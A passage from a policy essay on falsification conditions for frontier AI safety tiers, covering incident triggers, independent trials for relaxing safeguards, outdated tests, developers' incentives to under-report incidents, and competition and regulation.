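The developer can avoid some of this trade-off by using both triggers. After one incident, it would add the Tier 2 safeguards temporarily while investigators worked. After a second, it would withdraw the claim and keep the safeguards. A false alarm would lead to a few months of extra safeguards, and the developer wouldn't have to declare a threshold wrong after one incident.

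If the developer counts incidents by calendar year, one in December and another in January are not counted together. A rolling window counts them together but raises the false-alarm rate to about 1% a year. If use triples to 30 billion sessions a year, the claim allows 0.3 incidents a year, and the yearly false-alarm rate for a trigger of two rises to almost 4%. The condition should therefore measure its window in sessions and give the year only as a rough guide. As in the earlier calculations, attacks that rely on the same jailbreak should count as one incident.

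### When the tier is too strict

A lack of incidents can't show that Tier 2 safeguards are unnecessary, because the safeguards may have prevented them. So the second condition in the table uses a trial with the safeguards off. This condition assumes that untrained teams would almost never succeed without the model.

If the claim is true and exactly 30% of teams would succeed, the chance that two or fewer of 20 succeed is about 3.5%. If only 5% would succeed, that chance is about 92%. One trial therefore separates the two possibilities fairly well.

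A mistake here would be more dangerous than in the first condition, because it would remove safeguards from a model that needs them rather than add unnecessary ones. The developer therefore asks for two trials. If they are independent, the chance of wrongly relaxing safeguards falls to about 0.1%, while the chance of rightly relaxing them when the true rate is 5% is still 85%. Two trials that used the same poor tools would not be independent, since both could underestimate the model in the same way. A different organisation should therefore run the second trial with its own tools and methods.

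The developer should relax its safeguards in stages as well. It could remove the classifiers first for hospital security teams and other vetted defenders, then for everyone else if nothing goes wrong. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

A condition like this would also make it possible for trials to refute a precautionary classification. If the developer adds that two failed trials would change its mind, critics who think the classification is too cautious know what evidence to bring.

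The case for relaxing safeguards depends on how much they burden users as well as on the model's low ability, because safeguards that burden users little may be worth keeping even on a model that is probably harmless. The developer could also ask outside security professionals to examine 500 randomly chosen requests that the classifiers blocked. If at least 400 came from people doing ordinary defensive work, the developer would have a reason to change the classifiers even if the model stayed in Tier 2.

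### Conditions go out of date

The strongest practical objection to specifying tests in advance is that they can quickly become outdated. Anthropic raised this objection when it gave up prespecified tests in 2024, because its most accurate tests changed so often that it made little sense for its board to approve them in advance. A condition that names a practice network from 2026 may be useless in 2028 if every model can break into that network by then.

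When Anthropic reviewed the first version of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. In one area, its tests had not been designed to show the sixfold buffer that the policy required between current models and a threshold. Anthropic judged that none of these problems had put anyone at much risk. It then replaced the buffer with a looser requirement, because nobody could predict buffers with confidence.

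A three-day delay hardly matters, and a rule that leads to reports about it can waste people's time. The buffer, however, favors fixed numbers on balance. If the policy had required only an "adequate" margin, Anthropic could have assumed that it had one. Because the policy set the margin at six, staff found out that their methods could not measure it.

Developers can keep the claim fixed while updating the test. They might promise that untrained teams will fail against a reasonably well-defended network, and let outside testers replace the practice network each year. Each condition could expire after 12 months, to match the yearly reassessment that the EU code requires. The old condition would apply until the new one took effect. The developer would judge every incident by the version in force when it happened, so it could still loosen a condition, but not to excuse an earlier incident.

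### Reasons to look away

A developer that has to withdraw a claim after two incidents has a reason not to find the second. Suppose an average of two incidents occur each year, but the developer detects only half of them. Its chance of counting at least two in a year is then 26%, compared with 59% if it detected them all. The developer could lower its detection rate without hiding anything, by spending less on investigations.

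A developer could also dispute whether each incident qualifies. If the limit is $10 million in losses, the developer will be tempted to argue that a loss was only $9 million, or that the attackers would have succeeded without the model. Outside judges help settle such disputes, but they can rule only on incidents that someone brings to them.

Some of the evidence should therefore come from people the developer doesn't control, such as insurers, police and the companies attacked. The code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and generally to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could then find that a placement claim has failed, even if the developer never looked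 for the failure.

Signatories also have to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a falsification condition weakens that reassurance because each report brings the developer closer to withdrawing a claim. One remedy is to penalize concealment more than failure. For example, an incident could count twice if the developer should have reported it but outsiders discovered it instead.

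Secrecy is harder to deal with when the developer has a good reason for it. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's November report. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Attackers might similarly learn from a published condition how much they could do before the developer responded.

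Before release, the developer could give the full condition to the AI Office or an outside reviewer and publish a digital fingerprint of it. This is a short code computed from the text, which reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters a word. When the condition expires, the developer would publish the text, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer in the meantime, but the developer could not rewrite the condition after an incident.

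### Developers that make no promises

Conditions bind only the developers that adopt them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta is not listed. A careful developer that has to slow down after two incidents may lose customers and influence to a careless one that doesn't.

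Defenders of flexibility argue that a company writing rules for future models will get some wrong, and may then have to choose between following a bad rule and breaking its word. Anthropic has always been free to revise its policy, so outsiders who thought its commitments were unbreakable had misunderstood them. It now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. It grades these openly and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

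Anthropic still makes some firm promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. The promise may therefore require nothing when the evidence about rivals is unclear, as it probably usually is in a close race.

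A developer that can revise its rules is most likely to do so when a rule becomes burdensome, which is also when outsiders most need to know whether the rule was right. If it can change the threshold, the test and the response after seeing the evidence, it has not committed to any claim that the evidence could prove wrong.

A developer can cite competition to justify carrying on after a falsification condition is met, but not to deny that its framework was miscalibrated. After two incidents, it could admit that its threshold was too high and still decide that adding safeguards when rivals don't would only send users to a less careful rival. It would have to publish the admission and its reasons for carrying on. Anthropic's policy already has a similar procedure. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk, it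 must describe the competition and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its oversight trust must approve the report. A falsification condition would specify in advance when the company has to start that procedure.

Recent events also suggest that a leading developer can tolerate some delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks matters when the leading American companies are often only a few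 months apart, but a developer might lose much more if it had to wait a year for new safeguards, so the delay doesn't show that the worry about competition is mistaken.

Amodei also called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would let regulators block a model's release or even its training. A law could require every developer to register falsification conditions before releasing a model. This would remove most of the disadvantage to careful companies where the law applies, but developers elsewhere could still ignore it.

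Regulators would also have to check the trigger levels, because a developer could comply by choosing one that would almost never be met. In the cyber example, if the true rate were two incidents a year, a trigger of five would be met only about 5% of the time. If developers had to publish that figure next to each condition, anyone could see how much error the condition would miss.
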